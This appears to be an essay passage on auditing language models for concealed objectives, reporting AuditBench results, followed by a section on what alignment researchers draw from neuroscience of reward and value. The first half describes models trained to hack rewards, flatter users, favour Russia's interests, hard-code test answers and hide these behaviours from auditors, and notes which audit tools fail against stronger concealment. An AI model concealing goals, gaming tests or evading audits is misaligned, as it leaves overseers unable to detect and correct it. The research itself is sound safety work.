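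In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a harder test by training a language model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective from people who asked. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective without being told it. This shows that people can discover a concealed objective, but not that they can do so by reading activations. One technique that Marks and colleagues introduced, having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, requires no access to the model's internals.

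Four teams and one model are also too few to compare methods. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

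| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Uses activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's part | No | 53.2% |
| Many varied opening words forced into the model's reply | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Steering towards honesty did harm because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions. The five other tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. With stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the rate by three to four points. They were therefore least useful on the models most like a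 system that hides its aims well.

Part of the failure was that the agent didn't understand what the evidence implied. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers to the test cases. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable features found some related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

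Even when researchers train a behaviour into a model, they need to check that the model shows it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller base model, Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the base model did. Only seven passed, so an investigator who found nothing in one of the other six might have been largely right.

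The way researchers plant a behaviour can also make it too easy to find. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models trained on documents containing a false fact often revealed it when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network, so values that emerge diffusely over ordinary training may be harder to find. Their tests also identify which behaviour a model has, whereas a small value error is a matter of degree. A closer test would plant two preferences at known strengths, let one drift slightly, and check whether a probe could detect the change before it appeared in the model's choices.

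### What alignment researchers take from the brain

Mineault and colleagues are hopeful that methods from neuroscience can help audit and correct AI systems. But they suggest that AI researchers may already have absorbed many of the useful ideas, and that more could now flow from AI research to neuroscience. They are more doubtful about identifying what the brain is trying to maximise, because different reward functions can explain the same data and the standard methods for inferring reward from behaviour work only on small problems.

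One of their suggestions is to work backwards from dopamine. In the standard theory, dopamine signals a prediction error

δ = r + γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

where r is the reward, V is the estimated value of a state and γ is a discount on the future. Someone who measured δ and knew γ and both values could solve for r. With γ = 1, a signal of 0.2 and a rise in value from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward would be 0.1. The method needs an accurate reading of V first, so it cannot avoid the problems of decoding value. Mineault and colleagues also warn that dopamine signals vary between cells and with the animal's internal state.

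Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks researchers should start with the drives, learning rules and experience that shape the adult cortex, because what an adult has learned is too complicated to understand directly. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which he estimates makes up 96% of it, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which evolution largely hard-wired. The steering subsystem supplies the rewards and innate drives that train the learning subsystem. The OFC and vmPFC belong to the learning subsystem, so on this view decoding value from them reads what human motivation has produced rather than its source.

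According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Byrnes proposes that the two subsystems are connected by circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict the steering subsystem's responses from activity in the learning subsystem. This would explain why someone who makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist feels ashamed, even though the steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist. Thought Assessors work much like probes, except that the brain trains them itself and uses their output. Byrnes expects to find them mainly in the striatum, where Bartra and colleagues found the most consistent value signals. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, and only one predicts how good or bad a thought is overall. Reading only that one would miss predictions of, for example, fear or laughter.

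Byrnes's essay supports this picture with studies of songbirds and flies, but he concedes that its details lack validation. He also acknowledges that developers do not train language models this way, and that if such models prove sufficient for general intelligence, his account will have little bearing on their safety. He expects future systems to be more like brains. Even if he is right, knowing a system's reward would not be enough to know what it had learned to pursue. The maze network, for example, was rewarded only for reaching the cheese, but it learned to go to the corner.

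Researchers disagree about whether the critic holds human values. The hopeful view is that human preferences are mostly a critic's estimates of future reward, so an AI system built the same way would have a single component that people could read and perhaps edit. Sceptics reply that a person who has never taken heroin may have a reward system that would respond strongly to it, yet she doesn't want it and avoids it. They argue that her aversion lies in what the actor has learned over her lifetime, so someone who examined only her reward circuitry would get her values wrong.

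Those who locate a person's values in the critic reply that the critic trained the actor, and that when a person imagines the consequences of addiction, the critic evaluates them as terrible. If this is right, the critic holds a person's values only in combination with that person's model of the world, so an observer trying to read those values would have to present the critic with the right imagined outcomes. This is harder with language models, because the actor may be deployed without a critic.

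*Asterisk* names Beren Millidge as one of the few other researchers who have connected this picture of the brain with alignment. A related proposal is that human values lie mainly in concepts people learn from language and culture, and are only loosely connected to innate drives. That would make language models a more natural place to look for human values than reward circuits, since the models learn from the same writing. But a model can represent people's values accurately without sharing them.

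Some researchers hope that brains contain a mechanism for values that is separate enough to study on its own, which would make much of alignment a technical problem. Others think most of the difficulty is deciding what would count as a value inside a system, a question close to Hayden and Niv's relativity problem. They prefer to start with networks because an experimenter can test a proposed answer by editing the network and watching what it does. An answer that worked for only one kind of network would still be useful, even if it revealed nothing about brains.
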